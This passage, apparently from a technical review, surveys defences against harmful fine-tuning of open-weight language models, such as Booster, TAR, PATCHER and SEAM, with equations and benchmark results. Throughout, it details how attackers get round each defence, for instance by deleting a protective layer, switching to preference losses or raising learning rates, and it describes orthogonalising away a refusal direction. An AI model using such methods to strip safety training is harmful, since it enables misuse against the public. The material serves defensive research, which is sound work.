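Mixing in harmless data probably makes any method that works by shrinking the harmful gradient look more effective. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of recent gradient size. In a mixture, the harmless examples largely determine that estimate, so a small harmful gradient remains small in proportion. On purely harmful data, the estimate comes from the harmful gradient alone, so Adam scales the small gradient up. Booster could therefore slow a poisoned run on a fine-tuning service much more than it slows an attacker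 who trains only on harmful examples.

### Antibody and the hybrid defence

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, start from a neighbourhood and arrive almost at Booster. They define the sharpness of the harmful loss as its value at θ minus its lowest value within distance ρ:

S(θ) = H(θ) − min H(φ) over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ.

A low S would be a real neighbourhood guarantee, because no weights within ρ could have a much lower harmful loss. However, they estimate the minimum with a single normalised gradient step, which makes S the same as Booster's penalty with s = ρ. The remaining difference is the weight λ. Booster keeps it constant, while Antibody recomputes it at every step:

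λₜ = max(0, ξ − ∇S·∇A/‖∇S‖²),

where ξ is a constant. If ordinary refusal training already reduces the sharpness fast enough, the weight is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough for the combined step to reduce S at the required rate.

Antibody also trains the model to give a generic refusal after the simulated harmful step. Both parts take place before release, so a developer of an open-weight model could use them.

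The last part of Antibody works only if the provider runs the later fine-tuning. For each example in a batch, the provider divides the probability the model gives to the example's answer by the probability it gives to a generic refusal, and examples with higher ratios get more weight. In a batch of two, with ratios of 10 and 0.1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so the example whose answer is less probable than a refusal contributes almost nothing. Because the weights in a batch always add up to one, the method can only shift weight from harmful examples to harmless ones, which is impossible when the whole batch is harmful. An attacker who has the model's weights can also avoid the method by using an ordinary training program.

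Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with a fifth of the data harmful, and added Antibody's parts one at a time. The harmful score was 23.9 with ordinary safety training, 13.0 with the sharpness term, 4.4 after adding the reweighting and 1.2 after adding the refusal term. Of these three versions of Antibody, only the one with the sharpness term alone could survive an open release. The researchers added the refusal term on top of the reweighting, so the experiment doesn't show what the two release-time parts, the sharpness and refusal terms, achieve together. Booster scored 9.1 in the same setting, better than the sharpness term alone.

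Nguyen and colleagues separated the data for defence, attack and evaluation, which overlapped in the collection used for Booster. They also checked the mechanism and found that, before fine-tuning, gradients on harmful examples were smaller than under ordinary safety training and smaller than those on harmless examples. They added the reweighting because small harmful gradients can still add up over many updates.

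Huang, Zeng and colleagues ran Antibody as a pre-release defence and tested it on purely harmful data. Across two models and three datasets of about 100 harmful examples each, the attack's final success rate was between 0 and 19 per cent, compared with 21.5 to 78 per cent for undefended models. This is some evidence that Antibody's pre-release parts can resist a small attack.

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (September 2026) combine Vaccine and Booster in a hybrid defence. They compute the refusal gradient with perturbed activations, add Booster's difference of two harmful gradients, and update the weights with the sum. All of this happens before release and takes about four times as much compute as ordinary safety training.

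Their test is too small to rank the methods. They gave Llama-2-7B ten harmful prompts before and after one pass of fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, with no undefended model for comparison and one run per configuration, apart from a repeat of the hybrid. All versions refused every prompt before the attack. Afterwards the hybrid refused two (four in the repeat run), Vaccine alone three and Booster alone five. The hybrid had the lowest average score from an external moderation system, 0.315 against 0.401 for Booster alone. The Booster term may have had little influence here, because they set its λ to 0.001 by default. Booster's own tests used 5, and even a value of 0.1 left a harmful score of 25.6. The clearest result is that each version lost at least half its refusals in a single pass.

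### Setting harmful gradients to zero

Gradient Immunity is the strictest defence in this group, because it sets the gradient from selected harmful examples to exactly zero. Huang, Zeng and colleagues insert a fixed layer after the last of the model's main processing blocks. The layer receives a list of numbers h, the hidden state, for each token. It multiplies h by a number that depends on h itself:

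O(h) = c h, with c = h W hᵀ.

The defender chooses the matrix W so that hW = 0 for every hidden state h from a set of harmful examples. To do this, the defender stacks those hidden states into one matrix and finds its null space, the set of vectors perpendicular to all of them. Then W = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space.

During training, a gradient G arrives at the layer's output. By the product rule, the gradient passed back to the earlier layers is

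cG + 2(G·h)hW.

When hW = 0, c is zero as well, so both terms vanish and the example has no effect on any earlier layer.

A three-dimensional example shows both the effect and its drawback. Suppose the harmful hidden states are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The null space is then the third axis, and W keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero. A harmful state such as (1, 2, 0) gives hW = 0 and passes no gradient back. A harmless state such as (1, 0, 2) gives c = 4, so the layer outputs (4, 0, 8) and gradients still flow.

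A second fixed component, the inverse adapter, undoes the layer's scaling of the harmless state. For an output y, yWyᵀ equals c³. Here it is 64, so c is 4, and dividing (4, 0, 8) by 4 recovers (1, 0, 2). The inverse adapter cannot recover the harmful state, because the layer turns it, and every other state whose third coordinate is zero, into (0, 0, 0). The layer therefore makes the gradient exactly zero only by erasing the hidden state.

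The exact construction also works for only a limited number of harmful examples. A third harmful example with a non-zero third coordinate would leave no direction at right angles to all three. In real models, a null space remained for at most 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset.

The version that Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested is therefore approximate. They build W from the directions in which the harmful hidden states extend least, and calculate the ratio

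r(h) = ‖hW‖/‖h‖.

A gate in the training calculation sets the gradient to zero when r is at or below a threshold. The hidden states are no longer exactly erased, so the inverse adapter can restore them. The restored model's most likely next token always matched the original's on 500 harmless examples.

The layer and its inverse together return h unchanged, so changing an earlier weight still changes the model's answers. The harmful loss still has a slope at the released weights, and the gate only keeps that slope out of the calculation that ordinary training uses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues do not claim protection against other kinds of optimisation.

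Within those limits, the gate can protect for longer than a zero gradient at one point. Small batches can undo a zero average gradient, but here each blocked example contributes zero gradient on its own. If the gate blocks all of the attacker's data, the earlier layers don't change, so the hidden states stay the same and the gate blocks the same examples at every later step.

The main test met that condition by design. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attacked Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with harmful examples from three datasets. For two datasets, they used the same 100 examples to build the layer and to attack the model. For BeaverTails, a larger and more varied collection, they used 100 examples to build the layer and another 100 to help set the threshold. In every case they set the threshold at the highest ratio among the defender's harmful examples, which included the attacker's. The attack's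 success rate was the same after training as before, between 1 and 7 per cent. This confirms that the gate works as intended, but it is little evidence of how the gate handles harmful examples that the defender has never seen.

Harmful BeaverTails examples not used to build the layer still tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, so a threshold can cover some unseen data. But the two groups overlap. A threshold that blocked every harmful reference example in BeaverTails also blocked 21 per cent of safe examples for Qwen and 31 per cent for Llama, and honest users would lose those examples from their own training.

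Further training can also move hidden states out of the calibrated region. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues continued training the Qwen model on data unlike the calibration set, at the learning rate of their main attack, the gate still blocked every harmful example, but the share of safe examples it let through fell from 79 to 59 per cent. At a learning rate 7.5 times higher, it no longer blocked any harmful examples. They also warn that even small changes to the input format can make the null space ineffective.

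The threat model covers ordinary supervised training with about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. It excludes any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected layer. Such attacks are much of the problem in an ordinary open release, because the attacker holds every parameter and the code that runs them, and can remove the layer and its inverse without changing the model's answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues assume that the provider protects the layer in some way, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. Their work on merging is preliminary, so Gradient Immunity currently offers more to a provider who keeps control of part of the model than to one who releases all of it.

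### Blocking some directions leaves others

A less restrictive defence might block only the directions that harmful training usually takes. Lu and colleagues argue that this cannot remove all descent directions. They consider an attacker who changes a weight matrix W only by

ΔW = BAᵀ,

where A is a list of random numbers that the attacker never changes and B is a list that training can adjust. This is LoRA with rank 1 and half of it frozen. If M is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to W, the gradient with respect to B is MA.

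MA is zero only if A lies in the null space of M. If M is not zero, its null space has fewer dimensions than the whole space, so a random A lies outside it with probability one and leaves a descent direction. The same holds if a defence removes some directions from the gradient, as long as part of the gradient remains.

However, the slope may be very shallow. If A has length one and d entries, the typical length of MA is the length of M divided by √d. For d = 4,096, the slope within the random subspace is about 1/64 of the full slope. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their result is local and doesn't imply that training will reach a harmful model.

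Lu and colleagues' experiment provides that further evidence for one case. They drew eight random choices of A and trained only B on harmful data. All eight runs reached a harmful score above 65, and the changes to the weights were nearly at right angles to one another. Evidently, many different weight changes can make an aligned model harmful. The results don't show that training in every subspace would work, and Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on models with each of the defences above.

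The argument also does not apply equally to all of these defences. Booster's penalty shrinks the length of the whole gradient, although Lu and colleagues describe Booster as blocking particular harmful directions. For Booster, the proposition therefore shows only that some slope remains, however small. On the examples that Gradient Immunity blocks, the earlier layers receive zero gradient during training, so the proposition's condition fails there.

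Lu and colleagues' own defence instead constrains the model's final hidden state. At every step of later fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the hidden states for a few harmful questions close to those of the original safe model. In their main test on Llama-3.1-8B, with a tenth of the training data harmful, the harmful score was 5.8 with the penalty and 67.8 without it. Using a single question in the penalty was enough to lower the score to about 6. The penalty is part of the training objective, so it protects a service whose provider runs the fine-tuning, but an attacker who trains downloaded weights can leave it out.

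## Defences that train against many simulated steps

Defences that simulate a single attack step have worked poorly in image recognition. An adversarial image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the maximum permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. Classifiers trained on images made this way looked robust, but attackers who took several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, could still fool them almost every time. Madry and colleagues showed in 2017 that training against many-step attacks worked much better, and this became the standard approach.

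The same approach is harder to apply to weights than to images, because an image attacker can make only small changes. If each pixel may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and each step changes it by 2, eight steps cross the whole permitted range. A few dozen steps can therefore search it fairly thoroughly. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from work on image attacks, which is that doubling the number of attack steps should not increase the attacker's success, since few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

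An attacker who modifies the weights has no such boundary, and each further step may reach weights that no earlier step could. Doubling the number of steps once without effect is therefore weaker evidence here that the defence holds, because the attack may not have gone far enough yet.

### The two loops and their cost

Training against many steps takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender plays the attacker and trains a copy of the current weights θ on harmful data for K steps:

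z₀ = θ, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇H(zₜ).

In the outer loop, the defender updates θ to lower

A(θ) + λR(z_K),

where R is low when the attacked copy still behaves as the defender wants. The defender then discards the copy and attacks the updated θ. The structure comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Here the defender looks for starting weights from which it learns one task badly.

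Each outer update requires K gradients just to simulate a K-step attack. A defender who makes 750 outer updates against 64-step attacks has to run 48,000 attack steps. Covering 1,000-step attacks in the same way would take 750,000 steps, while the attacker only has to train once.

The outer update also needs to know how a change in θ would affect the end of the attack. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

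(I − ηQ₀)(I − ηQ₁) … (I − ηQ_K₋₁) ∇R(z_K),

where I is the identity matrix and Qₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss at zₜ. Computing this exactly means working back through the whole attack. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, storing the weights at all 64 steps would take about a terabyte.

Most defenders of large models therefore use a first-order approximation, which drops the product and keeps only ∇R(z_K). This assumes that any shift in the released weights shifts the weights at the end of the attack by the same amount.

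The assumption becomes less accurate as attacks get longer. With one parameter and a harmful loss of constant curvature h, where ηh = 0.01, the dropped factor is 0.99ᴷ, which is about 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.00004 for 1,000. After 1,000 steps the attack's endpoint barely depends on its starting point, so the defender has hardly any influence over it, but the first-order gradient does not reflect this. If the curvature is equally strong but negative, the factor for 1,000 steps is about 21,000, so even a tiny change to the release moves the endpoint a long way.

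### First attempts on small models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). The goal was a very small language model that could identify people's professions from short biographies but would not help identify their gender. The simulated attacker trained for up to 16 steps and learned its own learning rate, while the defender raised the attacker's average loss over those steps. Because there were only two possible answers, a model that was always wrong would reveal the right one, so the method let the simulated attacker correct for swapped labels before measuring its loss.

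They then tested the defence with real attackers who tried 50 combinations of settings and trained for up to 1,000 steps. These attackers did about as well as if they had started from random weights. Without any simulated steps, the defence had no apparent effect. Training against 16 simulated steps therefore protected against attacks about 60 times as long, which is encouraging. However, the experiment measured how much data an attacker needs, and Henderson and colleagues left the question of how much computing power to later work. The attackers had only small datasets, and 1,000 steps on a handful of examples may teach a model little more than 100 would.

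*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image classifiers and generators. It simulated up to 50 steps, added up the errors of the attacked copies along the way, and alternated this with ordinary training to keep the model useful. It reported that fine-tuning a protected model for a forbidden task took about as much effort as training one from scratch, or more, across five optimisers and three fine-tuning methods.

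Deng and colleagues chose 50 steps to approximate the point at which fine-tuning converges. This is a strong assumption because, on the plateau discussed earlier, an attack can appear to have converged after 40 steps and then succeed at step 44.

Simply maximising the ordinary prediction loss makes training unstable, as Booster's developers also found. The defence instead uses losses whose gradients shrink as it succeeds. The same problem arose when researchers moved to large language models.

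### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes the first such defence for a chat model, TAR. TAR is mainly meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge useful for building weapons. The defender first installs an ordinary safeguard, which maps the model's activations on forbidden text to random vectors, and then runs the two loops.

In the main experiments, each simulated attack lasted 64 steps. For biological weapons, the defender drew the attacks from six types, which differed in their data and learning rate. Some trained on harmless text first and then switched to forbidden text. TAR computes its resistance loss at intervals along each attack and adds up the first-order gradients. A single 64-step attack therefore also covers shorter ones, such as those of 4 or 8 steps, though they all lie on the same trajectory. A separate term keeps the model's predictions and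 activations on harmless text close to what they were.

The choice of resistance loss mattered a great deal in TAR. Training it to maximise the attacker's prediction loss, as MLAC does, taught the model to make that loss spike in the first few steps, but the attacker recovered during the rest. A defence can therefore score well on average over a simulated attack and still fail before the attack ends.

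They switched the loss to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76, and a model at that level is guessing at random. With this loss, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

The main test used multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. The undefended Llama-3-8B answered 70.5 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly. TAR lowered this to 28.1 per cent before any attack, and the score averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 different attacks of 500 steps each. The best of the four other methods in the main comparison averaged 61.3 per cent after the same attacks. TAR's results for chemistry and cybersecurity were better, at 27.1 and 28.6 per cent.

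These averages overstate how well TAR resists someone who can choose the attack, because one successful attack is enough. Six of the 26 biosecurity attacks brought accuracy above 50 per cent, and the best one reached 68 per cent, almost as high as the undefended model. The six differed from the attacks the defender had simulated by using smaller steps, a different learning-rate schedule, or low-rank adapters. TAR is still a real advance, since almost every attack broke the other methods.

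An earlier version of TAR did not simulate attacks that switch between harmless and forbidden text, and two such attacks of 500 steps brought accuracy to 58.7 per cent on average. Adding a 64-step version to the training set cut the average to 29.7 per cent. So TAR can protect against attacks much longer than those it simulates, if they are of the same kind.

Longer simulations also gave longer protection. As K rose from 8 to 16, 32 and 64, the harmful loss took longer to fall. TAR's developers claim resistance to hundreds of steps. In five runs that differed only in data order, the loss stayed high for 500 steps but varied widely after that. They examined this variation after outside researchers found that TAR's protection at 1,000 steps depended on the data order.

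The protection also made the model less capable for honest users. The biosecurity version scored 54.7 per cent on a general knowledge test, down from 67.3. Much of this drop came from raising the weight of the resistance loss from 1 to 4. At a weight of 1, the model scored 62.5 per cent, but attacks restored its biosecurity accuracy to 39.9 per cent, compared with 35.2 at a weight of 4.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. In this setting, the resistance loss was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards the model for favouring a refusal over a harmful answer by more than a reference model does. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against TAR and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, TAR was the less safe of the two, with harmful prompts succeeding 31.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.7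 per cent for Llama.

The TAR paper also adapted two older methods, SOPHON and MLAC, to language models. SOPHON never produced a usable model, and MLAC lost more general ability than TAR while protecting less. Both methods needed substantial changes, so these results are better evidence of how hard they are to scale up than of how well they work on the small models they were built for.

### Generating the attack with a second network

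If the inner loop costs too much, a defender can try to predict its result. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote* (2026), train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the attack directly. It reads the activations of the defended model on a harmful prompt and outputs a small low-rank adapter of the kind that LoRA trains. Adding the adapter to the model is meant to have the effect of harmful fine-tuning. (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave the name Antidote to an unrelated method in 2024, which repairs a model after someone has fine-tuned it.)

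Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the defended model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce adapters that make the model prefer harmful answers to refusals. In the second, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model learns to prefer refusals even with the adapter in place. The defender measures usefulness without the adapter, so the attack does not interfere with that part of the training.

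One pass through the hypernetwork replaces all K steps, and the defender can compute exact gradients through it. But the simulated attack then has no defined number of steps. AntiDote trains against whatever adapters the hypernetwork has learned to generate, and nothing ensures that they resemble the result of 1,000 steps of real training. Sanyal and colleagues describe their attacker as unrestricted, but the one they train against can only make low-rank changes that a fairly small network can generate.

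The AntiDote paper tested ten models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on data that was one-fifth harmful. Afterwards, between 5.1 and 9.8 per cent of answers were harmful with AntiDote, compared with between 31.5 and 44.2 per cent with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning, models with AntiDote were at least as accurate on useful tasks as models with most other defences.

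This is a large effect, but it is little evidence about long attacks. Booster, which simulates only one step, averaged 9.6 per cent over the ten models, against 7.4 for AntiDote, and was slightly better on one of them. An attack that a one-step defence withstands this well is a weak test of more elaborate defences. The conference paper does not state how many steps the attacks took. It also reports results on 52 further attacks, but many of these are prompts, such as role-playing requests, that do not change the weights.

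### Reusing one long attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes a more direct approach to the cost. Its method, PATCHER, runs a long simulated attack and then uses the result many times. The defender trains a copy of the model on harmful data for T steps and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector:

δ = z_T(θ) − θ.

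For the next k updates, the defender keeps δ fixed and lowers

αA(θ + δ) + (1 − α)A(θ).

Here A contains only the refusal loss. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack, and the second trains it to refuse before the attack. The defender then runs a new attack from the updated weights and repeats the cycle.

The main experiments ran 15 cycles of T = 300 attack steps and k = 1,000 defence updates, with α = 0.5, for a total of 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence updates. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every update would have required 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

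Reusing the attack vector introduces error, because the vector goes out of date as the defender updates θ. The PATCHER paper shows that, for a small learning rate, reusing it for k updates adds an error of order η²Tk to the defender's gradient. In the paper's tests, lengthening the reuse from 200 to 500 updates made little difference. On one benchmark, AdvBench, attack success rose from 8.8 to 11.0 per cent. It reached 18.2 per cent at 1,000 updates, the setting used for the paper's main results.

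### What the error bound does and doesn't support

The theoretical case for long simulated attacks rests on a bound on how wrong the defender's gradient can be. The defender wants the gradient of the refusal loss after a real attack of T_test steps, but uses a first-order gradient from a simulated attack of T_train steps. Let σ be the size of the difference divided by the size of the true gradient. When σ is below 1, a small enough update still improves refusals after the real attack. Proposition 1 assumes that both attacks use plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate, and that the simulated attack is no longer than the real one. Then, up to terms of order η²,

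σ ≤ η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)).

M₋ limits how fast the gradient of the harmful loss changes, and M₊ does the same for the refusal loss. G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the refusal gradient over the steps the simulation leaves out.

A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The first term, which comes from the product of curvature factors that the first-order gradient omits, still grows with T_test. Suppose ηM₋ = 0.001 and the lengths match. The full form of the bound is then 0.999⁻ᵀ − 1, which passes 1 at 693 steps. For any longer attack, the proposition no longer guarantees that the defender's updates help, even though the defender has simulated the entire attack. The true error may be much smaller than the bound.

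The bound also does not explain much of PATCHER's measured benefit. The defence was not robust with 50 simulated steps, and it improved quickly as the number rose to 300. Yet for a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 lowers the bound by at most 13 per cent if the constants stay the same. Beyond 300 steps the gains diminished, whereas the bound keeps falling until 2,000. PATCHER's developers suggest that the simulated and real attacks diverge because they use different data, a possibility that the proposition's assumptions exclude. An accurate gradient gives the defender only an update direction, not a lower bound on the number of steps an attacker needs.

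### How PATCHER performed

The attack in the main test was 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using harmful examples mixed with school mathematics. The harmful examples came from one of three datasets. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used only one of these, BeaverTails, and had drawn different examples from it. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's harmful requests that each model fulfilled after the attack.

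| Defence | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with PKU-SafeRLHF | Attack with Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

When the attacker used the same kind of data as the defender, PATCHER cut attack success by two thirds, although the real attack was nearly seven times as long as the simulated ones. With Toxic-DPO, the advantage over ordinary training was 4.7 points, less than the variation between runs. The gap after the Toxic-DPO attack was larger on two other sets of harmful requests. Attack success was 15.7 per cent with PATCHER and 25.2 per cent with ordinary training on one set, and 57.3 and 71.1 per cent on the other.

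So simulating a longer attack during training can make protection last longer against fine-tuning that follows similar paths, but it doesn't prepare the model for different ones. Toxic-DPO may also be stronger attack data, since it did more damage to the ordinary model too, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from unfamiliarity. The difference hardly matters to a defender, because the attacker chooses the dataset.

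One PATCHER experiment varied the number of attack steps on a dataset of fixed size. Averaged over the different lengths, PATCHER reduced attack success by 51.4 per cent on AdvBench relative to ordinary training, and by 40.5 and 44.1 per cent on the other two benchmarks. The gap stayed roughly constant as the attacks got longer, which is some of the better evidence that a many-step defence can withstand attacks longer than those it simulated in training. Harmfulness may still have risen with more steps, since a constant gap shows only that it rose no faster than in the ordinary model. Extra steps on the same examples are also easier to defend against than extra examples, which gradually weakened the protection.

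The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The figures in the table come from one language model, Qwen3-Max. When four others scored the BeaverTails attack, PATCHER still came first with every judge, but its lead over ordinary training on AdvBench fell from 38 points to between 5 and 10. With one judge, PATCHER scored 20.5 per cent and ordinary training 29.2 per cent. PATCHER's own score changed little between judges, but the four others rated the ordinary model much safer than Qwen3-Max had.

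TAR's poor result in the table deserves even less weight. PATCHER trained TAR with a resistance loss weighted at 4.0, while TAR's own experiments on refusals used 0.1. TAR ended up far worse than no special defence at all, so its settings were probably wrong. For Llama-3-8B, PATCHER used the model released with TAR, which scored 80.8 per cent on AdvBench, against 90.7 for ordinary training and 56.4 for PATCHER. PATCHER also protected this larger model less well than the small one.

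The defence was also sensitive to other choices the attacker makes. Averaged over the three benchmarks, attack success was about 21 per cent in the main BeaverTails test, but a higher learning rate raised it to 64.4 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for ordinary training. When the attacker spent half of the steps on a preference loss, PATCHER lost almost all of its advantage. Attack success in two versions of this attack averaged 44.6 and 42.1 per cent, against 46.8 and 40.7 per cent for ordinary training. The refusal loss of PATCHER's model stayed low under the kind of training PATCHER had simulated, but rose under the preference loss. PATCHER's developers propose adding more learning rates, optimisers and losses to the simulated attacks. This would require even more computation, and the attacker could still choose a setting that was not simulated.

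## Defences that make harmful training damage the model

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defender can let the harmful loss fall as long as harmful training ruins the model before it becomes useful to the attacker. Three recent defences, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, aim for this.

Making harmful training damage the model is difficult because harmful answers consist of ordinary language. A model that can no longer write sentences can't predict the sentences in a harmful answer, so its loss on those answers is high. The attacker's training reduces that loss, and so works against this kind of damage. If the model collapses completely, the attacker's training has therefore failed. The damage could also be narrower, for example if the model memorises the attacker's examples and becomes poor at everything else.

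### Setting the two gradients against each other

Write g_h for the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c for the gradient of the capability loss. A harmful training step of size η changes the capability loss, to first order, by

−η(g_h·g_c).

This is positive when the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, so SEAM trains the model to make them do so. It measures their agreement by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

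At a cosine of exactly −1, any direction that lowers one loss to first order raises the other, so no small step improves both. Any higher cosine leaves a gap. At −0.9, the direction halfway between the two descent directions lowers each loss at

√((1 − 0.9)/2) ≈ 0.22

of its steepest rate. An attacker who could follow that direction would need four or five times as many steps, if the slopes stayed the same, and would lose no capability. At −0.99 the rate is still 7 per cent. Training only on harmful data doesn't follow this direction, because it ignores g_c, but an attacker can train for capability as well.

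Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, minimise

−H(θ) + αA(θ) + β cos(g_h, g_c),

where A is the loss on refusals, α is 1 and β is 0.01. The first term raises the harmful loss (in practice they use its logarithm, which keeps this from wrecking the model). They include it because a short attack might do too little damage. If the harmful loss starts higher, the attacker needs more steps, and each step should cost some capability.

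Like Booster, SEAM avoids second derivatives by using differences between gradients at the current weights and gradients a small distance ε away. The cosine term roughly triples the computation needed to build the defence.

### The capability gradient may be small

The cosine between the gradients does not depend on their lengths. A well-trained model is close to a minimum of its capability loss, so the capability gradient g_c is short. One harmful step therefore does little first-order damage, even at a cosine of −1. Lasting damage has to come from curvature or from later steps.

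Suppose the capability loss is ½x² and each harmful training step raises x by 0.1. If the defender releases the model at x = 0.01, the gradients of the harmful-training loss and the capability loss point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1), and the capability loss is 0.51 after ten steps. If the defender releases it at x = −0.01, the gradients point in the same direction (a cosine of +1), but the capability loss still reaches 0.49 after ten steps. The damage is almost the same because harmful training keeps moving in a direction in which the capability loss curves upwards. The cosine at the released weights doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving in such a direction.

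Wang and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty. Their bound on the error of SEAM's estimate shows that a small capability gradient also causes a numerical problem. To leading order, the error is at most

(ε/2)(L_h/‖g_h‖ + L_c/‖g_c‖),

where L_h and L_c limit how fast the curvature of each loss changes. If g_c becomes ten times shorter, its part of the bound becomes ten times larger.

In practice, the gradient g_c may not be tiny. SEAM computes it on small batches from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. A capable chat model that writes in a different style from those answers will still have a nonzero gradient on them. In that case g_c partly measures style, and a higher loss on Alpaca does not necessarily mean the model is less capable.

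The cosine term does cause the collapse, however, even though the first-order argument explains only how the collapse might begin. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, attacks left the model's capability largely intact. In one strong attack, β = 0.001 gave a harmful score of 0 and an average benchmark accuracy of 25.1 per cent, while lowering β to 0.0001 gave a harmful score of 67.5 and an accuracy of 47.3 per cent.

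To explain the rest, Wang and colleagues plot harmful and benign gradients of the defended model in a two-dimensional projection. The angle between the projected gradients is more than 90 degrees, so they conclude that harmful training inevitably reduces performance. This doesn't follow, because the gradients may agree in directions that the projection leaves out. Even if the true angle were 100 degrees, a step halfway between the two directions of steepest descent would reduce both losses at 64 per cent of their steepest rates. The plots also describe the model before the attack, and most of the damage happens later.

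### How SEAM performed

The main test used 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples to defend Llama-2-7B. The attack then trained the model for 250 steps on 1,000 new harmful examples. The harmful score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and capability is average accuracy on four benchmarks. Before the attack, capability was 50.8 per cent with SEAM and 51.6 without. The table gives post-attack results averaged over 20 runs.

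| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | Harmful score, undefended | Capability, undefended | Harmful score, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lower learning rates, the defended model mostly stayed harmless and lost some capability. At the two highest learning rates, its accuracy fell to about chance level for a four-choice test, and its answers became strings of common words such as "the", "to" and "can". Such a model assigns a low probability to any fluent text, so the attacker's loss was presumably also high.

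Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmful score is above 10 and its capability is above 30. By that standard, none of the 11 attacks in their main comparison compromised Llama-2-7B, including those with 10,000 examples. But three attacks elsewhere in the paper did produce compromised models. When the defence used seven categories of harm and the attack used seven others, the lowest learning rate gave a harmful score of 11.7 and a capability of 49.7. Two Llama 3 models were also compromised at one learning rate each, with harmful scores of 17.5 and 12.6 and capabilities of 40.4 and 35.5. All three harmful scores were far below those of the undefended models, so these are weak successes for the attacker, but they show that the defence doesn't always leave the model either harmless or broken.

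The longest attacks on SEAM used low learning rates and ran for up to 50,000 steps. At the lowest rate, the harmful score was 6.3 after 2,500 steps and 9.9 after 12,500, while capability fell from 45.5 to 39.2. By 50,000 steps the model had collapsed, with a harmful score of 0 and a capability of 25.7. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't simply wear off, but the harmful score was still rising at the last measurement before the collapse, so a copy saved between those two measurements might have scored well above 9.9.

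An attack that uses no harmful gradient does not trigger the damage. In weight orthogonalisation, the attacker finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and edits the weights so that they can no longer write to it. This attack succeeded on 98 per cent of harmful prompts with SEAM and 99 per cent without it. Further training on 500 more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36 per cent, but that protection comes from how the model represents refusal and has little to do with opposing gradients.

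SEAM had little effect on ordinary fine-tuning. The defended model scored 94.4 per cent on film-review sentiment and 17.3 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 94.0 and 18.8 per cent for the undefended model. Training on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless didn't make the model collapse either, which matters for users in fields such as medicine or security.

### Training in a collapse after one step

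Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CTRAP*, specify what the broken model should do, which is to repeat one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the prompt. Their collapse loss K is the average of −ln p(error) over positions in ordinary dialogue, so it is low when the model predicts "error" everywhere. The defender minimises

A(θ) + λK(θ − s g_h),

where A covers both refusals and helpful answers, and s and λ are both 0.1. The first term keeps the released model useful. The second asks for a model that would be close to collapse after one simulated harmful step.

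To first order,

K(θ − s g_h) ≈ K(θ) − s(g_h·g_K),

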